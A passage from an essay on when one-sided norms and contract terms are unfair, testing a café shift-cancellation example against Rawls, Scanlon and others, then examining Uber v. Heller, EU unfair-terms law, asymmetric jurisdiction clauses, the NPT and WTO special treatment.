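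Ferguson also argues that workers can waive any right they have to a fair wage. If rights protect people's interests, he says, a right against being hired at $3 makes little sense without a right to be hired, since having no job is worse for the worker. He is comparing a $3 job with no job, but being unable to accept less can be an advantage. If nobody could work for under $6, the employer who makes $10 from an hour's labour would offer $6. If each worker can waive the right, the employer will make waiving it a condition of the job. This is why individual workers can't opt out of a legal minimum wage.

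Ferguson's argument is more persuasive when neither party is in need. He imagines an academic with a comfortable salary who takes a badly paid side job to fund an expensive photography hobby. The pay may be unfair, but she understood the terms and could easily have refused. It would be odd for anyone else to insist that the employer had wronged her.

### From single deals to standing norms

Ferguson says his arguments do not straightforwardly apply to exploitation by an entire economic system. *Exploitation and Unjust Structures* (2025) criticises applied philosophers for defining exploitation so narrowly that social structures have no part in explaining why it is wrong. Wenner and Gray, in *Structural Injustice, Exploitation, and Static Non-Ideal Theory*, similarly criticise debates that take social structures as fixed. This criticism matters for one-sided norms because a norm is part of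 the background to many deals.

Suppose every employer in a valley pays day labourers $3 an hour because that is the wage people there expect. A single employer can say that the alternative to a job at $3 is no job. That defence doesn't work for the norm, because if the people of the valley gave up the norm, they would still need labourers and would come to expect some other wage. That wage could well be $6, which would still leave every employer a profit of $4 an hour.

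The nonworseness claim gives much less support to an unfair norm than to an unfair deal, because it starts from someone's freedom not to deal with the other party, and a society can't avoid having some expectations about pay, housework or who gives way on the pavement. Wertheimer compared an unequal marriage with a fair marriage, not with staying single. A husband who leaves all the housework to his wife can't excuse himself by saying that she would rather be married to him than not.

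Sometimes no fairer norm is possible. If the labourers' work brings in only $3.20 an hour, a norm of $6 would put them all out of work, and the employers' defence works as well for the norm as for each deal. So a defender of the norm has to show that no fairer one is possible, not just that the labourers prefer $3 to nothing.

Consent also counts for less. A labourer who takes a job at $3 has agreed to that job, given what employers in the valley pay, but nobody asked the labourer whether $3 should be the usual wage. The greens who ask for 3 are in the same position. Even if every green validly consents to every deal, that is not consent to the rule that yellows get more.

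Some theories that were hard to apply to the hiker's case are easier to apply to norms. It is hard to say what price for one apple would meet a stallholder's needs, but easier to ask whether people who work full-time under a norm can afford food and rent. Roemer's test also becomes easier to use. If the greens withdrew and dealt only with each other, they would divide equally and get 5 instead of 3, while the yellows would get 5 instead of 7. The yellows therefore gain from the greens' presence and the greens lose from the yellows' presence, although nobody planned this and each deal benefits both sides. On Roemer's definition, this is exploitation only if the yellows also dominate the greens.

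Blame is harder to assign here. An employer who pays $6 while rivals pay $3 may lose customers and have to close, which would leave the labourers worse off. An employer may therefore be right to keep paying close to $3 for now, but has less excuse for opposing a change that would bind all employers at once. Outsiders are also less innocent than in the hiker's case. A neighbour who thinks $3 is the proper wage, and grumbles when a labourer asks for more, helps keep the norm in place without hiring anyone.

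## Whether the rule can be justified to the side it disfavours

An employer can tell a labourer that everyone in the valley pays $3 an hour. That explains the wage but doesn't justify it to the person who has to live on it. Philosophers have proposed several tests of whether an unequal rule can be justified to the side that does worse under it, and these are easiest to compare when applied to the same case.

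A café has ten workers and an owner who manages it herself. She may cancel a shift at an hour's notice, but a worker who wants to miss a shift must tell her a week ahead. Each worker signs up for five shifts a week at $100 each. On average the owner cancels one of the five because of rain or a lack of bookings, and by then the worker has spent $30 on childcare and bus fares. Each worker therefore ends up with $370 a week, and the owner makes $1,600.

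The café could have other rules. The owner could keep her right to cancel but pay half the wage for a cancelled shift, which would cost her $500 a week in wages and, say, $100 in bookkeeping. If both sides had to give a week's notice, she would offer each worker only four shifts to avoid paying idle staff, and she would lose customers on busy days. If both sides could cancel at an hour's notice, the cook might drop out just before opening, and nobody would earn anything that day.

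| Rule | Each worker's week | The owner's week |
|---|---|---|
| Present rule | $370 | $1,600 |
| Present rule with half pay for cancelled shifts | $420 | $1,000 |
| Both sides give a week's notice | $400 | $900 |
| Both sides give an hour's notice | $340 | $600 |

### Changing places

The simplest test is to ask the owner how she would like the rule if she were a worker, but changing places gives each side an argument against the other. The owner would probably hate the rule if she were a worker, and a worker would hate to lose $600 a week if he were the owner.

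Immanuel Kant pointed out a similar problem with the Golden Rule in 1785. A criminal could tell the judge that anyone on trial would want to be acquitted, including the judge. If that were a good argument, courts could never punish anyone. The judge also has to consider the victim and anyone the criminal might harm next.

Adam Smith's solution was to look at a conflict through the eyes of "a third person who has no particular connection with either" side, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002). A third person would notice both the worker's wasted bus fare and the owner's empty tables, but it is less clear what they would decide. Critics worry that an observer with no feelings or interests would be indifferent to both sides. We could add that the observer is wise, but that doesn't help unless we already know what a wise person would choose.

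A fair observer can accept different rules for the two sides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes equal treatment from treating people as equals. A court that jailed every accused person for a year, guilty or innocent, would treat them equally but not as equals. Letting both sides at the café cancel at an hour's notice would also be equal treatment, but it is the worst rule for everyone.

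### Choosing without knowing one's side

Rawls's veil of ignorance removes the temptation to favour oneself. Rawls imagines people choosing principles of justice without knowing their class, their talents or even what they want from life. They do know general facts about psychology and economics, and they choose from a list of the main theories of justice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains. They could know, for example, that cancelled shifts are hard on parents, but not whether they themselves have children.

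Rawls argued that people who did not know their own place in society would choose equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity, and the difference principle. The difference principle allows inequalities in income, wealth, "powers and prerogatives" only if they make the worst-off group better off than it would be under any alternative system (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

To apply the principle to the café, we find the worst-off group under each rule and choose the rule under which that group does best. The workers are the worst off under every rule, and they do best with half pay, at $420. The notice periods would still be unequal, but both sides would do better than if each had to give a week's notice. Because the principle covers powers as well as income, the owner also has to show that her power to cancel helps the workers. With half pay it does, because she would offer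 them only four shifts if she couldn't cancel.

Rawls meant his principles for a society's main institutions, so they are better suited to judging a law on notice for cancelled shifts than the rule of one café. The worst-off people in the country may be unemployed people rather than the café's staff, and a law that made it expensive to cancel shifts could make it harder for them to find jobs.

### Comparing complaints

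People apply T. M. Scanlon's test, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), knowing who they are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it would break any set of principles that "no one could reasonably reject" as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. To test a principle, we compare the strongest objection anyone has to it with the strongest objection anyone has to each alternative. It is reasonable to reject the principle if some alternative gives nobody as strong an objection.

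An objection counts only if people in that position would typically have it. A worker can object that the café's rule stops him from planning his week and that he may lose a day's wage when the rent is due, but he can't reject it just because he hates the sound of the phone. The owner's strongest objection to half pay is that she would lose $600 a week.

On the figures alone, her objection seems stronger. Half pay would cost her $600 and give each worker only $50, and Scanlon's test considers people's objections one at a time. Even added together, the ten workers' gains would come to only $500. But the workers start with far less than she does. Parfit (2003), in *Justifiability to each person*, argues that considering only what a principle does to single individuals causes problems when some people are already much worse off than others.

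One solution is to ask how much the money matters to each person. The owner would still make $1,000 a week, more than twice what a worker gets, while a worker may need the $50 to pay the rent on time. If so, the workers have the stronger objection and can reasonably reject the present rule. The owner could answer that she has debts and might have to close. That would be a much stronger objection than a smaller profit, but she would have to show that it was true.

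Critics say that reasonable rejection adds nothing, because we have to know that a rule is wrong before we can say that it is reasonable to reject it. Ridge (2001), in *Saving Scanlon*, replies that the objections must be personal. The worker objects that *he* can't plan his week or pay his rent, and he has this reason whether or not the rule is wrong. We then compare his reason with other people's. This answers the charge of circularity, though somebody still has to judge which reason is stronger.

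### Complaints that are not about money

Suppose the café adopts half pay. The workers now earn more than they would under any of the other rules, but the owner still chooses whose shift to cancel and needn't say why. A waiter who complains about the broken oven may never get a Saturday shift again. Even if the owner has never punished anyone, the waiter has reason to keep quiet and laugh at her jokes.

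The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this domination, which means being subject to someone who can interfere with your choices without having to answer for it. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. Vrousalis used domination to explain exploitation, but a worker can object to being dominated even if the owner makes no money from it. Half pay therefore fails this test, even though it passes the tests about shares.

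Other rules prevent abuse but don't make up the workers' lost pay. The café could cancel shifts by a formula, under which the next person on a rota stays at home without pay if fewer than 30 people have booked by eleven o'clock. The workers draw up the rota and can check the bookings themselves, so the owner can't use cancellations to punish anyone. But they still get only $370 when they could get $420. The café could reduce that loss by combining the rota with half pay for cancelled shifts.

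Workers may also object that a rule treats them as inferiors. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in 1999 that the point of equality is for people to live together as equals, and that evening out good and bad luck does not achieve this. *The Fair Share Theory of Conventional Normativity* (Lovett 2025) discusses the work of Niko Kolodny, who explains inferiority partly by unequal regard, as when someone cares less about one person's interests than another's.

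Lovett gives the example of someone who dresses sloppily but criticises colleagues for not dressing well. This person puts himself above them, even if he gives them money for better clothes. The café's owner does something similar if she scolds a waiter for giving six days' notice and then sends him home as he is about to start work, even if she pays him half his wage.

But Lovett's principle can't apply to every unequal rule. Doctors don't put themselves above patients by asking for a medical history and keeping their own private, because only the patient needs a diagnosis. At the café, though, both sides need notice, the owner to find a replacement and the waiter to cancel the childminder. If the owner thinks only about her own need, she treats his time as less important than hers.

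### Whether the rule does its job

In *Evaluating Bad Norms*, Thrasher (2018) asks how to judge norms such as revenge and honour killing without simply applying the standards of one's own culture. Thrasher proposes comparing how well norms serve their function, using tests that people can carry out. This approach judges norms as better or worse than one another, which makes it less useful to call them good or bad.

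This is useful because people often compare a norm with an ideal that nobody could put into practice. Half pay is clearly feasible. Since 2017 Seattle has required large shops and restaurant chains to pay staff half their wages for hours cut from a posted schedule. The café could try it for two months and count the empty tables, missed shifts and workers who leave.

The difficulty is deciding what a norm is for. If the café's rule exists to match the number of staff to the number of customers, the present rule and half pay serve that purpose equally well, and the $50 is irrelevant. Some norms exist mainly to protect an advantage, as Ullmann-Margalit thought, and they may do so extremely well. To count this against them, we have to say that a norm's purpose is to serve everyone it binds. We then need a way to compare what different people gain and lose, which returns us to the question Rawls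 and Scanlon were trying to answer.

Judging a norm against feasible alternatives can also be too lenient on long-standing unfair norms, because whether an alternative is feasible depends partly on who would resist it. If every café owner in town refuses to consider half pay, the present rule may be the best one available, but only because the owners, who gain from it, have blocked the others. An outsider with no power over the owners may have to accept their refusal, but the owners can hardly use it to justify the rule.

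### Whether an unfair norm binds anyone

Suppose the café's rule is unfair. A waiter may still wonder whether he does wrong by giving two days' notice, leaving aside anything he has signed. He has a reason to comply if he might lose his job, but that alone doesn't give him a duty to comply. A patient can likewise have a reason to pay a doctor 50 guilders under the table without having a duty to pay.

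Valentini argues in *Respect for Persons and the Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms* that norms can create duties by themselves. On the opposing view, we should stop at red lights because it is safer, and the norm itself creates no duty. Suppose you leave your barbecue outside your tent, and the family next door uses it while you are away and puts it back clean. Nobody is worse off, and a rule allowing harmless borrowing would be just as acceptable. Yet the family seems to have done something slightly wrong, and Valentini thinks only the existing property norm can explain this.

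In Valentini's account, a norm exists because people are committed to it, and we owe it to others to respect their commitments. A person can therefore have a duty to follow a norm without believing in it. In *Obligations and Respect for Social Norms*, Klosko retells Valentini's example of Abel, who takes off his shoes in a Hindu temple although he finds the reasons for the custom unconvincing.

*Do Socially Constructed Norms have Moral Force?* (Valentini 2024) sets limits on the duty to respect people's commitments. The commitments must be authentic, rather than the product of coercion or brainwashing. They must also be morally permissible, and respecting them must not be too burdensome. Even then, other considerations can outweigh the duty.

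At the café, the workers' support for the rule doesn't count if they would drop it once they stopped fearing for their jobs. If each of them privately rejects the rule but wrongly thinks the others accept it, Valentini would say no real norm exists, while Bicchieri would say one does. But the owner's commitment may be sincere, and if enough other people share it, the waiter is free of the duty only if the rule is impermissible or burdens him too much.

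Valentini leaves readers to supply their own account of what is permissible, and the examples of impermissible norms, such as slavery and caste, are extreme. A rule that is only somewhat unfair might still bind the waiter a little. He could break it for a good reason, such as a sick parent, but would owe the owner an explanation. She would owe him something too, because he also has commitments. Valentini says that when refugees make big sacrifices to fit in with local norms, they suffer a wrong that the host society should reduce if it reasonably can.

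Nieswandt (2024), in *Must I Honor Your Convictions?*, doubts that we have a general duty to honour other people's convictions. Lovett doubts it too, because Londoners would have no duty to play rock-paper-scissors for seats on the bus even if everyone in France were committed to their doing so. Lovett also thinks that most people pick up norms without much thought. In an experiment by Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, three-year-olds watched an adult play with objects and then told off a puppet for playing with them differently. If adults absorb norms in much the same way, their commitment to a norm is little evidence of their considered choices.

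Lovett's alternative starts from collective duties. If it takes five people to lift a log off a stranger, the five have a collective duty to lift it. Larger groups have such duties too, for example to see that workers get enough pay. These duties are hard to fulfil without norms, because people are selfish and can't easily predict what others will do. People therefore have a duty to maintain norms that help, and each person has to do a fair share by accepting and following them. On this view, diners in New York should tip, even though the norm mainly benefits waiters.

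On this view, the café's rule has force only if it serves a morally serious goal, and filling tables is not one. On a hospital ward, patients' safety would oblige nurses to give a week's notice. But that duty would not entitle the hospital to cancel their shifts an hour before they start, so one half of an unequal rule can bind people even when the other half is unjustified.

To decide whether a norm is good enough to bind people, Lovett asks what would probably replace it. Suppose the goal is for the café's workers to earn a decent living. If half pay would replace the present rule, they would get $420 instead of $370, so the present rule does not bind them. But if both sides would start cancelling at an hour's notice, the workers would get $340, so the present rule does bind them. This is strange, because the owner could give her workers a duty to obey just by making the alternative worse.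 It would be better to compare the rule with what would replace it if everyone, including her, did their fair share.

### How to resist

The two theories have different implications for people who want to change an unfair norm. Under Valentini's theory, the waiter may ignore an impermissible norm but doesn't have to do anything about it. Lovett holds that people who lack a good norm have a duty to help set one up, which may involve campaigning for it or following it before others do. If this also applies when a bad norm is in the way, the duty falls on the owner and her customers as well as the workers. That seems fair, since the workers have the most to lose by speaking up.

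It also matters who gets hurt. In Lovett's view, people who jump a queue wrong those waiting in it more than anyone else, because those waiting are the ones who foreseeably lose. If the waiter fails to turn up on Saturday, the other waiters have to serve his tables. But if all ten workers tell the owner that from next month they will accept cancellations only with half pay, most of the cost falls on her, and she has time to prepare.

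Van Schoelandt (2018), in *Moral Accountability and Social Norms*, argues that resentment is fitting only when people can reasonably expect each other to recognise the demand in question, and that shared norms make this possible. So an owner who has never heard of half pay may not deserve much resentment for not offering it, but she loses that excuse once her workers have explained why they need it.

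### When the tests disagree

A common objection is that impartial tests don't give definite answers. Behind the veil, someone with an equal chance of being any of the café's eleven people would expect about $482 a week under the present rule and $473 with half pay. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people behind a veil should choose the rule with the highest average utility. If every dollar mattered equally to everyone, they would keep the present rule. Someone who wanted above all to avoid the worst outcome would choose half pay.

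That cautious strategy is called maximin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position*, Rawls later said that maximin could not justify the difference principle by itself, though it looks like a direct argument for the principle.

The two ways of choosing disagree less than they seem to, because a dollar matters more to a person with $370 than to one with $1,600. If utility is the square root of income, the average is about 21.5 with half pay and 21.1 under the present rule, so both favour half pay. They would disagree again if half pay gave each worker only $1 more and still cost the owner $600. The difference principle would require half pay even then, and most people would probably think that unreasonable. The tests are more reliable for ruling out bad rules than for choosing between decent ones.

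### Why the owner should listen

The owner might reply that she knows she is the owner. Half pay would still leave her better off than having no café, so mutual advantage doesn't rule it out, but mutual advantage doesn't give her a reason to give up $600 a week either. Thomas Nagel, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accepts that everyone's good is equally important from an impartial point of view, but asks whether that point of view should dominate our decisions, given that each of us has our own life to live.

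Scanlon thinks morality matters to us because we care about being able to justify what we do to others. Hieronymi, in *Of Metaethics and Motivation*, thinks philosophers have underrated the appeal of this account. Most people do seem to care about this, including most café owners, who would rather their staff didn't think them unfair, but the account won't persuade an owner who doesn't care.

Hume noticed that we speak only for ourselves when we call a man our enemy, but expect everyone to agree when we call him vicious. If an owner calls a waiter irresponsible for leaving without notice, she appeals to a standard she expects him to share, and he can ask whether her own conduct meets it. She can avoid the question by saying only that his leaving is bad for business, but then she gives up trying to justify the rule to him.

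Her lack of a motive doesn't make the rule fair either, just as having armed guards doesn't entitle a landowner to beat trespassers.

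## How contract law and treaties test one-sided terms

If the waiter sues the café's owner over a cancelled shift, a judge has to decide who wins. Nearly every contract favours one side a little, and people couldn't plan if judges rewrote every deal they thought unequal. Courts therefore use tests that pick out only the worst terms.

In Canada and many other countries, judges can refuse to enforce a contract, or part of one, because it is unconscionable. Roughly, a contract is unconscionable if the weaker party could not look after its own interests when it agreed, and got a bad deal as a result. Judges first used the idea to protect young heirs and people who were poor and uneducated. The idea now also covers contracts that people accept on their phones.

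### A driver in Toronto

David Heller delivered food in Toronto through Uber's app. To start work, he had to accept a contract of about 14 pages by clicking "I agree" twice, and he couldn't negotiate any of it. One clause sent every dispute to mediation and then to arbitration, a private hearing before someone other than a judge. The rules of the International Chamber of Commerce governed both steps, Dutch law applied, and the place of arbitration was Amsterdam.

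In 2017 Heller started a class action in Ontario, arguing that Uber drivers were employees and that Uber was breaking the province's employment law. Uber asked the court to halt the case because he had agreed to arbitration. Starting an arbitration would have cost him about US$14,500, or roughly C$19,000, excluding legal fees and lost earnings. He earned C$400 to C$600 for a week of 40 to 50 hours, so the fees equalled 61% to 91% of his annual earnings before tax and expenses. A driver claiming C$2,000 from Uber would have had to pay more than nine times that to pursue the claim. The contract didn't mention the fees, and Uber hadn't attached the rules that set them.

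In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020), eight of nine judges held that Uber's arbitration clause was invalid. Justices Rosalie Abella and Malcolm Rowe, writing for seven of them, applied a two-part test for unconscionability. First, the parties must have unequal bargaining power, meaning that one of them can't adequately protect its interests when they make the contract. Second, the bargain must be improvident, meaning that it unduly benefits the stronger party or unduly harms the weaker one. Judges assess the bargain as it stood when the parties made it, so a reasonable deal doesn't become unconscionable because one side's luck changes.

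The test for an improvident deal depends on what went wrong in the bargaining. If the weaker party was desperate, like a ship's captain who needs rescuing at sea, almost any deal helps them. Judges should therefore ask whether the stronger party gained too much, for example by charging far more than the usual market price. Wertheimer's theory of exploitation leads to much the same answer for the hiker in the desert. If the weaker party didn't understand what they were signing, judges should ask whether the terms defeat their reasonable expectations.

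Heller was in the second position, because even a driver who read the whole contract would have had no reason to suspect that a reference to the Chamber's rules hid a fee close to a year's income. The majority concluded that no reasonable person who understood the clause would have agreed to it. The clause also made the rest of the contract nearly worthless to him, since he could enforce his other rights only through a process he couldn't afford. Heller didn't have to prove that Uber meant to take advantage of him, because drivers lose just as much when a company exploits them unintentionally.

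### The judges who disagreed

Justice Russell Brown agreed that the clause was invalid but thought the majority's test was dangerously vague, because almost every contract involves some inequality of bargaining power. The older cases protected people with a particular weakness, such as an elderly person with failing mental powers who sold property for a fraction of its value. Heller's only disadvantage was a standard contract that every other driver had also accepted. If that was enough, courts could review the terms of any standard contract, and a company might lose because of a weakness it knew nothing about. Brown also objected that the majority had judged one clause without weighing the rest of the bargain, including the income Heller earned from it.

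Brown relied instead on an old rule that people can't sign away all access to an independent decision on their legal rights. A high enough fee has the same effect as a ban on claims. At the hearing, Uber's lawyer would not concede that even a $10 billion fee would necessarily block a claim. Brown noted that, on the majority's reasoning, Uber might have saved the clause by stating the fee openly, even though Heller still couldn't have paid it.

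Brown's reason fits this clause better but covers fewer terms. It would not help a driver whose contract let the company cut his pay at will, if he could still bring a claim cheaply.

Justice Suzanne Côté dissented. She thought that Heller should honour his agreement because he could have taken as long as he liked to read it, and that he was not helpless, since he had made more than 300 complaints through Uber's own system. In her view, anyone should expect a legal dispute to cost money, and the arbitrator could have held the hearing outside Amsterdam. She also argued that any unfairness was mutual, because Uber would have to pay the same fees to bring a claim. She feared that there might be less work for people like Heller if courts made standard contracts less reliable.

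The argument about equal fees is weak. A fee of C$19,000 shuts out someone who earns C$500 a week and barely affects a multinational company. Uber also handled the customers' payments and took its share of them, so it presumably had less need to make claims against drivers. Côté's proposal to send the case to arbitration on condition that Uber advanced the fees is more attractive, since it would at least have given Heller a hearing. Brown replied that Uber would then have to do the same for every driver who couldn't pay, and that neither side had agreed to that.

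### Terms that consumers cannot negotiate

The European Union has a broader rule for consumers. Under *Council Directive 93/13/EEC* (1993), a term that the parties did not individually negotiate is unfair if, "contrary to the requirement of good faith, it causes a significant imbalance" in their rights and obligations, to the consumer's detriment. A term counts as not negotiated if the business wrote it in advance and the consumer could not influence its substance. A business that says it negotiated the term has to prove it, as Freie Universität Berlin's *European Consumer Law* explains. Unfair terms do not bind consumers, according to the European Commission's *Unfair contract terms*.

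To find an imbalance, a court needs a baseline. In a 2013 case about Mohamed Aziz's Spanish mortgage, the EU's Court of Justice said national courts should compare the term with the legal rules that would apply if the contract did not deal with the matter. To judge good faith, they should ask whether a business that dealt fairly with the consumer could reasonably assume that he would have agreed to the term in individual negotiations. Because the baseline is the law that would otherwise apply, a company can't defend a term just by saying that its customers are better off than they would be with no contract.

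Under the preamble to the Directive, courts should also consider each side's bargaining power and whether the consumer had an inducement to agree. A customer who gave up refunds for a cheaper ticket has a weaker complaint than one who was never offered a refundable ticket.

An annex gives examples of terms that may be unfair, such as one that lets the business change the contract without a valid reason stated in it. A contract with no end date can still let the business change its terms if the business must give reasonable notice and the customer is free to leave. Most of the US firms that Becher and Benoliel studied didn't promise any notice, so they would probably have trouble defending their clauses in Europe.

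The Directive does not allow courts to judge whether a plainly stated price is too high, so it would not help the hiker who paid $1,000 for water. It also protects only consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession, so it probably would not have covered Heller, who used the app to earn a living.

### The case for standard terms

A company with a million customers can't negotiate with each of them. If it uses the same terms for everyone, it saves staff time and can predict its legal costs, and competition may force it to pass on the savings. The US Supreme Court used this argument in *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991). Eulala Shute, who lived in Washington State, slipped on a cruise ship off Mexico, and her ticket required her to sue in Florida. The Court upheld the clause, partly because it expected fares to be lower if the company could be sued in only one place.

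A one-sided clause benefits customers if it lowers the price by more than it costs them. Suppose a clause saves a company $5 per customer, and the company cuts its price by $5. If the clause costs the average customer $3 in lost claims, customers are $2 better off on average. If it costs them $8, they are $3 worse off, and a rival could offer a better deal by dropping the clause and charging $5 more.

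But customers will switch to the rival only if they know about the clause. If they look only at prices, the rival seems $5 more expensive, so every company has a reason to keep the clause. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen (2014) tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software sellers and found that only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement. Most of those who did spent too little time on it to have read much. A few careful readers could protect everyone else if companies wanted their business enough, but this study found very few such readers.

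In 1960 the American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn suggested a compromise, which the Canadian majority quoted. In his view, customers agree specifically to the few terms they discuss, such as the price, and consent generally to the unread terms, as long as those are not unreasonable and do not undermine the main deal. A company can still save money by using one form for everybody, but it can't use that form to hide a term like the one in Heller's contract.

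### When both sides are businesses

Courts give businesses much less protection from each other. Loan agreements often allow the lender to sue in several countries but the borrower in only one, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. Lenders can defend this by pointing to their role, since once they have lent the money, their main concern is getting it back, and the borrower may have moved its assets abroad. English judges have generally accepted such clauses as a sensible way to allocate risk, while French judges long refused to enforce many of them.

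The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a clause of this kind in *Società Italiana Lastre SpA (SIL) contre Agora SARL* (2025). SIL, an Italian company, had agreed to supply Agora, a French one, with panels for a building in France. Under the clause, Agora could sue only in Brescia, Italy, but SIL could also sue in "any other competent court in Italy or elsewhere". The panels were defective, and the building's owners sued both companies in Rennes. When Agora tried to recover its losses from SIL in the same court, SIL objected that the case belonged in Brescia. Two French courts rejected the objection because they found the clause vague and unfairly one-sided.

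Varesis (2025), in *Asymmetric Jurisdiction Clauses after Lastre*, explains that the CJEU does not treat a jurisdiction clause as invalid just because it is one-sided. The EU's rules on jurisdiction do not require the parties to choose the courts of a single country, and an older version expressly mentioned agreements that benefit only one party. The rules also give some parties more options than others. For example, a consumer can usually sue a business in either party's country, while the business must sue in the consumer's country.

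The clause must be predictable, which means identifying the possible courts precisely enough for a judge to tell whether the case belongs in their court. It may include only courts in the EU or in countries that have joined the Lugano II Convention, such as Switzerland and Norway. It must also respect the special rules that protect consumers, employees and people with insurance.

Varesis doubts that those special rules support the Court's conclusion, since they give more choice to people who start out weaker, whereas SIL's extra choice came only from the contract. He also argues that unequal power affects whether a party really consented, which national contract law normally decides. Under the ruling, a small firm can still use national law to challenge a clause it accepted because of fraud or duress, but it cannot challenge a clause under national law merely for being one-sided. In April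 2025, France's highest civil court likewise refused to apply French rules on standard contracts to a clause that chose the Irish courts, according to Mayer Brown's *French court rejects attempt to use civil code to usurp Brussels Recast* (2025).

The same court applied the CJEU's ruling in four judgments on 17 September 2025 and accepted one-sided clauses that it would once have struck down. The word "elsewhere" had been a problem because it could include courts outside Europe. Latil (2026), in *De la validité des clauses attributives de juridiction asymétriques*, discusses a judgment in which the contract had no objective link with a country outside the EU and the Lugano II Convention. The French court therefore took "any other competent court" to mean any court competent under EU rules. A firm in Agora's position can therefore work out where it might be sued, but it still has fewer places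 to sue than the other party.

### Five states with nuclear weapons

Most treaties have no judge who can strike out an unfair term, so the parties have to justify the terms to each other. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, divides its members into two classes. It sets no deadline for the five members that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to give them up. All other members promise never to acquire any and accept inspections. In return, they have a right to civil nuclear technology and a promise of help with it, and every member, including the five, promises to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

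The five states' role is a poor justification for the treaty's one-sided terms. They are the permanent members of the UN Security Council, with special responsibility for peace, but the treaty bases their status on having tested a weapon by a certain date. When it opened for signature in 1968, the government in Taiwan still held China's seat on the Council, while the government in Beijing had the bomb. The rule is closer to the convention that a possessor keeps what it has, although people in the Yorkshire village lost their right to driftwood if they left it for too long, and the five states have no such deadline.

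Power explains the terms much better. Nobody could force the five nuclear states to disarm, so a treaty that required it at once would have had few or no nuclear members. Other states therefore have a reason to accept an unequal treaty if the alternative is no treaty. This does not show that the five deserve their position, because much of their bargaining power comes from being able to destroy other countries.

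The best defence of letting five states keep nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty is that the other members get something in return. A country without nuclear weapons gains a great deal if its neighbours also promise not to build them, but that benefit comes from the neighbours and would remain if the five disarmed. In return for their privilege, the five mainly offer a promise to negotiate disarmament. If they keep that promise, the inequality is temporary. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but none of the five has given up its arsenal and China's is growing.

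Members meet every five years or so to review the treaty. The latest conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as did the previous two, in 2015 and 2022. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports, citing diplomats, that the United States insisted on criticising Iran in the text. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer included an earlier passage condemning US and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

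That quarrel was not mainly about disarmament, so the failure is weak evidence that the five have broken their promise. The draft is better evidence because, according to Inter Press Service, the final version weakened much of the language on what nuclear states must do. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the lack of progress partly on the five states' unwillingness to discuss disarmament seriously. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, finds that governments still support the treaty strongly in words but do too little to carry it out.

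The other members have few ways to enforce the promise, and they can't amend the treaty without the consent of all five. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear bombs, took Britain to the International Court of Justice for failing to pursue disarmament. The judges split eight to eight, and the president's casting vote ended the case on the ground that the two countries had no legal dispute when it began. Like Heller, the Marshall Islands had no practical way to enforce its formal right.

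A member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, as North Korea said it was doing in 2003. But a state that leaves attracts suspicion and perhaps sanctions, and its neighbours may start to build nuclear weapons too.

### Easier terms for developing countries

Some one-sided rules in the World Trade Organization (WTO) favour the weaker party. WTO agreements contain about 150 provisions that give developing countries special rights and assistance, according to The Standard's *China will not seek new special and differential treatment*. Some allow them more time to carry out new rules. A poor country with few trained customs officers may need that time because meeting the same deadline as everyone else would be a much heavier burden on it.

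Deciding who qualifies is difficult. The United Nations lists the least developed countries, but other WTO members decide for themselves whether they are developing. China continued to call itself developing after it became the world's largest exporter of goods, and the United States complained for years that this was unfair. China could answer that its average income was still less than a fifth of the American average. Both facts are relevant, since exports show how much a country can affect others and income shows how easily its people can bear the burden of a rule.

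In September 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced that China would seek no *new* special treatment in current and future WTO negotiations, though he still called it a developing country (Xinhua, *China will not seek new special, differential treatment in WTO negotiations*, 2025). Fortune (2025) described the promise too broadly when it reported that China would no longer claim the benefits available to developing nations. The announcement therefore left China's rights under existing agreements unchanged, and it did not change how other members choose their status. Brazil and South Korea had made similar promises in 2019.

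If a country gets easier terms because it is poor, those terms should end when it is no longer poor. WTO members can at least argue about when that happens. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, no change in a country's circumstances can move it between the nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon classes, because its class depends on whether it had tested a weapon before 1967.

### What the tests have in common

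Courts and governments return to four considerations, though they give them different weight.

| Arrangement | How the parties agreed | How lopsided it is | What the disfavoured side gets | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heller's contract | By accepting a form he couldn't change | Only Uber could afford to bring a claim | Work through the app | Stop driving, but past claims still go to arbitration |
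| Consumer contracts in the EU | Usually by accepting a form | Unfair if the imbalance is significant | Perhaps a lower price | Freedom to leave can justify a right to change terms |
| SIL and Agora | As two businesses | One court for Agora, several for SIL | The panels | Agora could have used another supplier |
| NPT | By joining as states | Five keep their weapons and the rest may have none | Neighbours' restraint, civil technology and a promise of disarmament | Three months' notice in extraordinary circumstances |
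| WTO special treatment | By negotiation among members | Richer countries have more to do, or less time to do it | Trade with more countries under shared rules | Six months' notice to leave the WTO |

These considerations affect one another. A court will accept a more lopsided term if both sides understood it and could bargain over it. If two multinational companies agreed to Heller's clause, including the fee, a Canadian court would almost certainly enforce it. A benefit to the weaker side also counts for more if it is given in exchange for the term, like a discount for giving up refunds. Heller's income was not payment for accepting the arbitration clause in particular, although Brown was right that it was part of the bargain as a whole.

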